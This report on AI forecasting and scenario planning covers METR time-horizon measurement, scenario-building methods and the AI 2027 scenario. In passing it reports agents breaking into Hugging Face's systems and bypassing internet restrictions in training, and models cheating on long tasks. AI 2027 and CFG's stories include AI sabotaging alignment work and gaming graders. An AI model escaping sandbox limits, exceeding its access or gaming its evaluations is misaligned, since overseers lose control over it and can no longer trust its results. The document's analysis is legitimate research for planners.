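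How causes lead to consequences is also poorly understood. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks barely became harder between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through this easier range in 2024 and early 2025, which may explain part of the faster doubling of time horizons since 2024, but it cannot explain the growth from one hour to 16.

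Some of these measurements are more reliable than others. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the trend more. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer, and used estimates for the rest.

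A more serious doubt is whether progress on these tasks carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work, and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his first claim. In October the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By METR's 50 per cent standard, that suggests a horizon of around three hours or less.

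But the same figures show rapid progress on real work. In March the success rate for those tasks was only 23 per cent, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent over the same period. Results also varied widely by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 per cent success rate does not measure reliability. METR answers that its 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, which is a good reply about the trend, but the models are still unreliable at present.

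Planners can reasonably expect AI systems in 2028 to be more capable than today's, but they should not build a strategy that works only in one row of the table.

### The uncertainties that matter most

Two sets of published scenarios sort the remaining drivers in similar ways. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), uses five critical uncertainties: how capable AI is, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and the geopolitical context. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 drivers and kept nine. It dropped those that act mainly through other drivers, such as chip shortages or a public backlash, and those that are mainly results, such as job losses.

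That sorting suits a general study of AI policy, but other decisions could need a different sorting. For example, the think tank set aside a disruption of chip supplies from Taiwan because its effects would come through drivers already on the list. A ministry planning to buy its own chips would put that disruption near the top.

Five uncertainties bear on most large decisions about advanced AI. Each combines questions about how the world works with questions about what people will decide:

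| Driver | What is true? | What will people choose? |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | How far can AI speed up AI research before something else, such as computing power, limits it? | Will developers or governments slow training down? |
| Alignment, or whether AI systems follow their developers' intentions | Does any method still work when people can no longer check the system's answers? | Will developers wait for one before going further? |
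| Concentration of control | How quickly can rivals reproduce a leader's advances? | Will the leader publish its best models, sell access or keep them for itself? |
| US-China relations | How far apart are the two countries' best systems? | Will the governments race or accept limits? |
| Government response | Can inspectors detect a breach of the rules? | What rules will governments adopt, and will they enforce them? |

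These drivers affect one another. The Centre for Future Generations defines a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. It reasons that such a lead would leave more time to solve alignment and make it easier for governments to intervene. A narrow American lead over China could instead encourage both sides to cut corners on safety.

Recent diplomacy has settled little. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement in the think tank's scenarios is far more demanding. It would bind at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, to a limit on AI development.

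### How far apart are the forecasts of AGI?

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, since AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

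The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects much earlier change. In *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027, able to do the coding work of the best engineer at an AI company, but faster and more cheaply. The scenario reaches superintelligence, or AI far better than people at all cognitive work, by the end of that year. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year, but its median forecasts were somewhat later. People still dispute how closely events have followed the scenario.

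Different definitions explain part of the gap of more than 20 years. A superhuman coder need not be able to practise law or run a school, while the institute's AGI must outperform people who do. Forecasts on the site Metaculus also vary with the definition. In July 2026, its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system", which has to meet a stricter standard, in October 2032.

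The rest of the gap comes mainly from disagreement about how quickly a superhuman coder would lead to other abilities. The AI Futures Project expects such a coder to speed up AI research so much that other abilities follow within months. But if experiments, computing power or practical experience in each occupation hold progress back, then even if a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, AGI by the institute's definition could still take until the 2040s.

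METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi. At that range of speeds, a year of progress at the old rate would take about four to nine months. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's use in research, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that the researchers put that share at about 80 per cent.

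That makes the slowest forecasts harder to defend, especially as the institute ran its survey six months earlier and has since said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress. But a doubling of speed does not show that further doublings will follow. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The two camps disagree about whether it will compound. Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot examine the evidence most relevant to that question.

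### Facts and choices

Better measurement can reduce uncertainty about how fast AI speeds up research, but it helps much less in predicting what a company will do next. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a release planned for October.

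Nobody could have predicted these pauses from trends in capability, because the technology was still improving. OpenAI's managers chose to pause because of what they had learned about how its agents behaved. They might have decided otherwise, or a competitor might have used the pauses to catch up.

Published commitments would also have been a poor guide. In February Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause, yet in August it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. To anticipate such choices, a planner needs to know who can make the decision, what they would give up by making it, and what event might force them to make it. War games are better suited to this than extrapolation.

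Whether a choice counts as an uncertainty also depends on who is planning. The pause was a decision for OpenAI but an uncertainty for a government counting on the next model. GO-Science was writing for the British government, so it left possible British policies out of its scenarios. Officials could then test a policy against each scenario, which would have been difficult if the scenarios had already included the government's decisions.

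### Re-sorting the drivers

Some drivers become fixed while planners are still studying them. When the Centre for Future Generations began its project in August 2024, its long list of drivers included the US presidential election. By the time the project finished in April 2025, the result was known and only its consequences were uncertain.

More often, a signpost settles part of a question and leaves a narrower one open. The think tank's threshold for automated AI R&D is an AI system that can speed up the whole research process at least threefold. METR's estimate for Anthropic is lower, and it measures the pace of improvement in capabilities, which is slightly different. Still, a planner who listed "Will AI noticeably speed up AI research?" as a critical uncertainty in 2025 should now treat it as fixed, at least for one leading developer, and replace it with "Will the speed-up compound?"

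Drivers can also move back from fixed to uncertain, as the European deadline and Anthropic's pledge did, so it helps to record, beside each fixed item, the event that would make it uncertain again. The ministry considering a licence in 2026 could have written "proposal to amend" beside the August deadline, then reviewed its plans when the Commission made such a proposal.

### When a signpost stops measuring

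METR has warned on its tracker since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The reason is how METR calculates a model's horizon, h. It fits a curve that can be written as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and k sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which p is one half. To estimate h, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. If the model passes almost all of them, METR can tell that h is large but not how large.

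The problem was visible before the warning. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) pointed out this wide range in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* and concluded that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. Long tasks also gave models more chances to cheat. According to Metavert, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the runs scored as successes on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate.

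Suppose a government had decided in 2025 to tighten its rules once any model's horizon reached 32 hours. From May 2026, METR could not have given a reliable reading that high, however capable the models became. Officials might have taken the absence of such a reading as reassurance. A signpost therefore needs a second trigger, set in advance, that prompts a review when the test runs out of difficult questions. A model that has passed nearly everything may already have crossed the original threshold.

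METR has tried to extend its test. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The added tasks allow the test to measure more capable models, but human judges now have to decide what counts as success, which is slower and easier to dispute than an automatic score.

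METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. This is the budget at which an AI agent and a human researcher achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and the six models it tested had horizons between zero and $3,300. The measure records an amount of improvement rather than a pass or fail, so a strong model cannot run out of tasks. But the comparison comes from a single project, and METR is very uncertain about its estimate of the human cost, which is about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed.

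OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers compare perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi welcomes the proposal but objects that it covers only the first stage of training and that models which divide text into different units are hard to compare. OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A government that tracked only perplexity would have missed most of the progress between them, which came from later stages of training.

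Perplexity is also useful as a signpost only if developers publish their results, as OpenAI has now done. METR's report on Anthropic shows how easily a developer can withhold such information. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state what kinds of evidence were missing. A government that wants to rely on such a signpost would need its own right to see the data.

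## How are sets of AI scenarios built from uncertain drivers?

Once planners have decided which drivers are uncertain, they have to turn them into a few scenarios that a busy official will read. Five drivers with two outcomes each give 32 combinations, and nine give 512. Some planners keep only two drivers, which gives a grid of four boxes. Others keep more drivers and remove the combinations that make no sense, a method called morphological analysis.

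### The two-axis grid

Futuribles' *Scenario Building* explains that a group builds a grid like the one Shell's French company tried by using the two most important and most uncertain drivers as axes. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, advises planners to give each axis two opposite, specific ends.

The ministry that is considering a licence for the largest AI models could use the speed of AI progress and the number of leading developers:

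| | One developer dominates | Several developers compete |
|---|---|---|
| **Progress is fast** | The best system may never leave the company, so it never needs a permit. | Strong models arrive faster than the permit office can assess them. |
| **Progress levels off** | A few permits cover nearly every model that matters. | Cheap models catch up, and the size threshold covers the wrong firms. |

A group can do this quickly, and officials will remember the result, but the ends of each axis need to be chosen carefully. UNDP's sample axis for the pace of AI adoption runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption". It combines how fast people adopt AI with who benefits from it. Rapid but uneven adoption is at least as plausible as either end, yet the axis leaves it out.

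The two drivers may also affect each other. If automated research lets the leading developer pull away from its rivals, fast progress and close competition may not last long together. Planners who feel obliged to fill all four boxes will still write a scenario that combines them. *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method* warns that the grid is harder to use than it looks, and that even planners of the same school interpret it differently.

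The grid's main limitation is that it covers only two drivers. The ministry's four boxes would look the same whether the United States and China were in an arms race or had signed a treaty. A third axis would give eight boxes, and a fourth would give 16.

### Morphological analysis

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky pioneered morphological analysis for problems that have many dimensions and that nobody can reduce to numbers, according to Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*. It has four steps:

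1. List the drivers and the possible states of each one.
2. Combine every state of each driver with every state of the others.
3. Compare the states two at a time, and strike out every combination that contains an incompatible pair.
4. Group the remaining combinations into a few scenarios.

Comparing pairs saves a lot of work because one judgement can rule out many combinations. With nine yes/no drivers, for example, ruling out one pair of answers removes 128 of the 512 combinations.

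*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) gives three kinds of reason for calling a pair incompatible. Some pairs are logical contradictions. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, building only in the largest cities contradicted a policy of giving everyone the same quality of shelter. Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world, such as a plan to reduce disaster risk by preventing earthquakes. Planners also reject some pairs on normative grounds, because they consider them undesirable or bad practice.

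Normative reasons are the easiest to misuse, since a reader who doesn't know about them may mistake an unwanted future for an impossible one. In a later overview, *General Morphological Analysis*, Ritchey (2022) asks planners to label such reasons clearly.

### From 25 drivers to 512 combinations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) used morphological analysis for its 2025 study, and it published enough detail for others to check the work. Its staff call drivers parameters. They chose the original 25 because a change in any of them could alter major decisions about policy, investment or research, and they tried to make the nine they kept as independent of one another as possible. The study turns each of the nine into a question with a yes or no answer:

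| Parameter | What counts as "yes" |
|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | AI reliably does well-defined tasks of more than five steps that are common in low-to-average-paid jobs. |
| Automated AI R&D | AI can speed up the whole research process at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses it to do so. |
| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse, such as an attack that kills over a million people. |
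| Scalable alignment | A known method keeps AI to its developer's goals even when people can no longer check its work. |
| Narrow US lead | The leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. |
| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors. |
| Powerful open weights | The public has the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. |
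| US-China arms race | Both governments have launched very large projects to win a decisive advantage through AI. |
| Multilateral agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, China and the EU, accept a binding limit on AI development. |

Yes/no answers keep the number of combinations manageable but lose information. Under these definitions, AI that doubles the speed of research gets the same "no" as AI that doesn't speed it up at all.

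The think tank's staff looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions. They published four exclusions:

| Combination struck out | CFG's reason |
|---|---|
| No automated AI R&D and no scalable alignment | Misalignment is a smaller risk when AI is less capable. |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, without a multilateral agreement | The two leads cannot exist together. |
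| Powerful open weights and inadequate guardrails | The study focuses on futures in which people misuse open models. |
| A US-China arms race without automated AI R&D | AI would probably not become a national security priority without it. |

CFG does not say how many combinations these exclusions leave, but the number is easy to work out, because no parameter appears in more than one of the following groups:

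- Economically useful agents appear in none of the exclusions, so both answers remain: 2.
- If AI can automate research, alignment and the arms race can each go either way, which gives four possibilities. If it can't, there must be an alignment method and no arms race, which gives one more: 5.
- The front-runner, the narrow lead and the agreement have eight combinations, and the study strikes out one: 7.
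- Open weights and guardrails have four combinations, and the study strikes out one: 3.

That leaves 2 × 5 × 7 × 3 = 210 combinations, or 41 per cent of the original 512. Ritchey reports that checking pairs typically removes 90 or even 99 per cent of combinations. Unless the think tank made other exclusions it did not publish, most of the reduction to a handful of scenarios must have come from the grouping that followed.

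### Do the exclusions hold up?

The arms-race exclusion is the most open to dispute. CFG defines an arms race by what governments do, and governments can start huge projects because they expect a technology or fear that a rival will get it first. The United States began work on the atomic bomb years before anyone had one, partly because it feared Germany would build one first. Washington and Beijing could likewise spend tens of billions on AI that only doubles the speed of research, or that they hope will do so. Dropping this exclusion would restore 42 combinations, for a total of 252. In some of the restored combinations, a government might exempt its national champion from licensing even though the technology was far from automating research.

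As printed, the open-weights exclusion removes the futures that combine powerful open models with inadequate guardrails. But according to the accompanying explanation, CFG kept the futures in which people misuse open models and dropped those in which they don't. The explanation matches one of the finished stories, in which a research group strips the safeguards from a capable open model and a wave of automated hacking follows. The printed code is therefore probably a mistake. Correcting it swaps one combination for another, so the total is still 210.

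The corrected version still does not quite work, because none of the nine parameters records whether people misuse open models. The guardrails parameter covers closed models and biological design tools, and safeguards in a closed model do not prevent misuse of an open one.

CFG says it left out harmless open models to keep the set small and relevant, not because it thought them unlikely. Saying so follows Ritchey's advice about labelling, but the omission makes the set a poor guide for an official deciding whether to restrict open weights. The official would find scenarios showing the harm that powerful open models could do, but none in which they spread without large-scale misuse and a ban would sacrifice their benefits for little gain.

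CFG defines the narrow American lead in two ways, and the exclusion involving it makes sense under only one of them. The table of parameters defines the lead as less than a year, but the explanation of the exclusion describes the United States as at least a year ahead. The exclusion works if the lead is less than a year, because an American company that is a year ahead of everyone is also a year ahead of China. With a lead of at least a year, the same company would satisfy both conditions, so the exclusion would remove consistent futures. CFG presumably meant less than a year.

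The exclusion then also assumes that the front-runner is American. If a Chinese developer were a year ahead, the leading American developer would be behind, and therefore literally "less than a year ahead", so the exclusion would remove that future too. According to Ritchey, comparing pairs should expose badly defined concepts, and here an outsider can use it to find one.

CFG excludes futures where AI cannot automate research and no alignment method exists, because alignment matters little while AI is weak. That reason is sensible, but it supports merging these futures with the ones that have a method, rather than removing them. Removing them means that someone has solved alignment in every remaining future where AI cannot automate research. Yet in CFG's own story about stalled progress, nobody solves alignment, and AI agents learn to cheat the software that grades them. CFG seems to have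 merged the two cases when drafting that story.

### From combinations to stories

The team grouped what remained into broad situations that policymakers would need to consider, and asked whether changing one more parameter would alter the decisions involved. One such situation was a future in which AI automates research, the United States is only just ahead of China and there is no treaty. If open weights or a different alignment method made little difference to that story, the team did not write a separate scenario.

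This produced ten initial narratives. A panel of 20 experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry, then criticised the drafts. The team had assumed an arms race would end in acute conflict, but reviewers suggested the powers might settle into a long standoff. The published arms-race scenario includes both endings.

The final set, in CFG's *The future of AI*, has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. In Plateau, for example, developers run short of good training data, investors lose interest, and in early 2027 the leading company makes one last attempt with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In the ending "A bright winter", the attempt brings only modest gains, share prices collapse, and people gradually find good uses for the AI they already have. In "Decentralised mayhem", it succeeds, a rival publishes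 a comparable model four months later, and hackers get hold of it.

The second ending is hard to reconcile with one of Plateau's starting assumptions, that more computing power brings steeply diminishing returns. Plateau's timetable is also out of date. Progress in the story levels off by late 2026, but METR's November report found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Progress could still stall later, perhaps for the reasons the story gives.

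To help readers compare the scenarios, CFG places them on a chart whose axes are the speed of progress and the concentration of development. CFG says the positions are approximate. The chart keeps the advantages of a two-axis grid but avoids its main weakness, because the team considered the treaty and the arms race before drawing the axes.

### The British government's five scenarios

GO-Science used a similar method for its 2030 scenarios, with a larger role for outside experts. It consulted over 70 people from industry, academia and policymaking for the scenarios and a companion paper on risks. It drew up 27 uncertainties from desk research and workshops, then grouped them into its five critical ones. Taking two extremes for each gave 32 combinations. The team narrowed these to a shortlist of 13 by testing every extreme against every other, and experts voted for the five they found most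 diverse and interesting.

GO-Science then restored some of the detail it had removed and scored each finished scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Scenario | What happens | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Developers release highly capable open models, and misuse and accidents follow. | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Technology firms' specialised systems replace workers, and the public objects. | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
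| AI "Wild West" | Many groups run moderately capable systems, some of them built for crime. | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | The economy relies on a system too general for anyone to test fully. | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slower than expected, and investors move on. | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Using five broad uncertainties kept the task small, but each extreme had to combine several things. For instance, the "higher use" end combines everyday use of AI with businesses that are open about using it and a public that approves. A country where people rely on AI and resent it fits neither end. GO-Science acknowledged that its extremes were unrealistically simple. Scoring the scenarios from 1 to 5 only partly fixed this, because each combination still had a single score.

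GO-Science deliberately left out largely benign futures because officials needed difficult situations to test policies against, and because most of the experts thought good outcomes would require government action anyway. Since GO-Science chose its five scenarios to be difficult, they suit a stress test but are not evidence that the real future will be troubled.

The choice also limits what the tests can show. Cooperation between countries never scores above 3, and it reaches 3 only in scenarios where AI falls short of expectations. Officials therefore cannot test how a British policy would perform if AI became powerful and governments cooperated closely, such as whether a national licence would merely duplicate an international one.

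### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report, organise their scenarios mainly by how centralised AGI development is. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. Either one actor leads its development or several race closely, and each case has four possible results:

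| Result | Several actors race | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | A coalition of democracies leads. | The United States dominates, as in the 1990s. |
| America's adversaries gain power | A second cold war begins. | China dominates. |
| Both sides lose power | "The Wild Frontier" | "The AGI Coup" |
| AGI development stops | "The Corked Bottle" | War breaks out. |

This is a larger two-axis grid in which one axis is a result rather than a driver, so it suits a reader who wants to know how a given result might come about. The paper acknowledges that the axes are not fully independent, because governments' decisions also affect how many developers there are. Its futures were chosen for their impact rather than their probability, and were revised after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts. They include one in which China leads alone, which CFG's front-runner exclusion,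 read literally, would remove.

All three studies treat the concentration of AI development as a major uncertainty, but they did not reach that view independently. Jeff Alstott of RAND advised CFG and was one of the managers Pavel and colleagues thanked for their support. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also advised CFG, and the RAND report cites his work.

### What each set holds constant

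A driver that is the same in every scenario is one that the authors have treated as fixed, whether or not they say so. Readers can find these drivers by asking what never changes across the set:

| Study | Fixed in every scenario |
|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations | Training runs start from the same size and at first grow at least 2.5-fold a year. AI disrupts society even if progress slows. |
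| GO-Science | The most advanced models improve for several years. A few companies stay at or near the frontier. AI worsens existing harms such as disinformation, and more services rely on it. The British government adopts no new AI policy. |
| Pavel and colleagues | AGI is possible and would transform the world. |

GO-Science is the most open about this. It lists its "more certain" drivers separately and says they underlie all five scenarios to some extent. It also assumes that the British government does nothing before 2030, but only as a testing device, since it calls such inaction implausible.

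It was reasonable in early 2024 to assume that a few companies would stay at the frontier, because few others could afford the computing power. But this was not predetermined under the four conditions drawn from Wack's work, because GO-Science could not rule out cheaper training and included lower computing requirements in its own "open access" extreme. Planners using these scenarios today should check this assumption first.

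CFG's assumptions are harder to find, because it lists separate ones for each scenario and none for the whole set. In an appendix, it assumes that training runs initially grow 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, with growth slowing over time in both. So the set contains no future in which a war or a financial crash stops the growth of training runs at the outset. CFG also says there is "no business-as-usual scenario", but in the heading above that statement it calls non-disruptive futures only "unlikely". The stronger claim is hard to reconcile with "A bright winter", in which most people regard AI as just another tool by 2029.

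Pavel and colleagues state their assumption and warn that the scenarios lose value if it is false. In their set, AGI development stops because of caution or war, never because the technology fails. Officials who want to prepare for technical failure would need the Plateau or AI Disappoints scenario instead.

### Are there too many uncertainties?

In IMD's *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023), the management professor Stefan Michel argues that scenario planning no longer suits AI. He thinks it works well with one critical uncertainty, such as the price of oil. But AI interacts with at least 24 other technologies, including quantum computing and robotics, which he calculates gives 16,777,239 combinations. With so many linked uncertainties, he thinks planners can hardly write scenarios that are coherent, plausible and likely. He recommends that companies learn by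 using AI and adjust their strategy as they go.

The history is not quite as Michel describes it. Shell's planners varied economic growth, the supply of oil and the response of governments, as well as the price. But he is right that combinations multiply, and Zwicky developed morphological analysis for problems of this kind. Ritchey's reply is that the number of pairs grows much more slowly. With n yes/no drivers there are 2ⁿ combinations. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of drivers, each with four pairs of answers to check, so planners need 2n(n − 1) judgements:

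| Yes/no drivers | Combinations | Judgements about pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (GO-Science) | 32 | 40 |
| 9 (Centre for Future Generations) | 512 | 144 |
| 24 (Michel's technologies) | 16,777,216 | 1,104 |

With only five drivers, reading through all the combinations would be quicker than checking every pair. A team could check every pair of Michel's 24 drivers, but even if this removed 99 per cent of the combinations, almost 168,000 would remain. Morphological analysis alone is therefore not enough for his list. Planners have to shorten it first, as CFG did, by asking which drivers would change the decision. The ministry, for example, could ignore blockchain and wearable technology, which are both on the list, when deciding on its licence.

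Michel's point about interactions is harder to answer. Comparing pairs shows only whether two conditions can exist together, not whether one would cause the other, how long that would take, or what might emerge from ten of them at once. It can also miss a conflict among three conditions, so CFG checked triplets as well. CFG tried to address the other limits by writing its stories year by year and asking experts where the stories were unconvincing. The coherence of the finished scenarios therefore depends on the writers' judgement as well as on the method. The same is true of a two-axis grid, which has fewer drivers to keep consistent but ignores most of the interactions that worry Michel. Many planners would reject his demand that scenarios be likely, and CFG considered giving probabilities but decided not to.

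### What language models contribute

Language models now do some of the research and much of the first drafting. In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues describe how the food company Fazer and the insurer Unum used them in 2024 and 2025. Managers and planners first chose which of their company's assumptions to challenge. Models then helped to find evidence for and against these assumptions, turned workshop results into full narratives, and argued that the finished stories were implausible. The four authors, two of whom work for these companies, estimate that this halved the time needed to produce the narratives and videos at Fazer and cut it by 40 per cent at Unum. Fazer asked outside experts to review its scenarios, and Unum's staff read the original sources that the model had found. Such checks matter even for simple steps. Michel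 took his figure of 16,777,239 combinations from ChatGPT, and it is too high by 23.

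## What does one detailed scenario such as AI 2027 add, and should scenarios carry probabilities?

The Centre for Future Generations developed ten endings. The AI Futures Project spent more than a year on a single story, *AI 2027*, and said it aimed for predictive accuracy. Readers can check such a detailed story against events month by month, but it is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, even if it describes the most likely path.

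### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and started again. They drew on trends, war games, comments from experts and Daniel Kokotajlo's experience as a researcher at OpenAI.

AI 2027 follows an invented American company, OpenBrain. In early 2027 its AI comes close to automating all coding, and China steals the model's weights, which leaves China only a few months behind. AI then takes over more and more of the research. OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment work, someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone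 with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, which works.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland explains how the team used the quantitative forecasts that accompany the story. The team forecast computing power early and used the numbers directly in the story. They chose the AI's goals by listing hypotheses and picking the one they thought most likely. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how soon superintelligence would follow, came later, when moving events by a year would have required extensive rewriting. These later forecasts influenced the spacing of the milestones, but mainly they explained the team's reasoning. They are therefore weaker support for the year 2027 than a reader might assume.

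### What the story takes as given

AI 2027 assumes that computing power keeps growing quickly, that companies aim their AI at AI research, that the resulting speed-up compounds, and that training produces an AI with goals of its own. None of these assumptions meets the four conditions drawn from Wack's work. They are critical uncertainties, and AI 2027 settles each one way so that its story can continue.

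The committee's vote is the only event that AI 2027 plays out both ways. The slowdown ending depends on that choice and also on an assumption about the world, that a few months are enough to make the AI safe. Lifland says the team tried for a while to write a good ending in which alignment took longer, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic.

That failed attempt illustrates what a single detailed story can add. A planner filling in a grid of yes/no answers can tick "multilateral agreement" without saying who signs it, or how they manage to sign while one side is three months behind and catching up. An author who has to describe those three months soon notices the problem. But the attempt may also have failed because the authors did not think of the right agreement.

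### The most likely year and the median year

In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland call the path it depicts "something like our mode", as distinct from their later median. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50 per cent. With invented numbers, a forecast made in April 2025 might look like this:

| AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
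|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 13% | 33% |
| 2029 | 11% | 44% |
| 2030 | 9% | 53% |
| Later, or never | 47% | 100% |

The forecaster's most likely year is 2027, and the median is 2030. For a story set in one year, 2027 is the best choice, though it has an 85 per cent chance of being wrong.

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the project began and 2028 by publication. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts for readability, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is about an 80% chance that events move more slowly. Many readers missed this, and Lifland thinks the title contributed to the fixation on one year.

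Planners cannot build a typical path by combining the median dates for each milestone either. In the interview, Lifland gave 2032 as his median for an automated coder, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using it for coding. His median for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything was 2035. Those dates are three years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones was only about 15 months. Both steps have a small chance of taking very long, which makes the second median date later.

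### How it has held up

In early 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Individual results varied a lot:

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
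| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over American rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The authors graded their own predictions and had some discretion in how they did it. They averaged the results by category, which gave 58 to 66 per cent. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75 to 84 per cent, because 7 of the 15 concerned computing power, which grew mostly as predicted. To their credit, they chose the lower figure. They also admitted an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. METR's 80 per cent time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace that the authors' model implied.

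In AI 2027, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after the scenario was published. At 0.65 times that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between December 2027 and July 2029. The authors then moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

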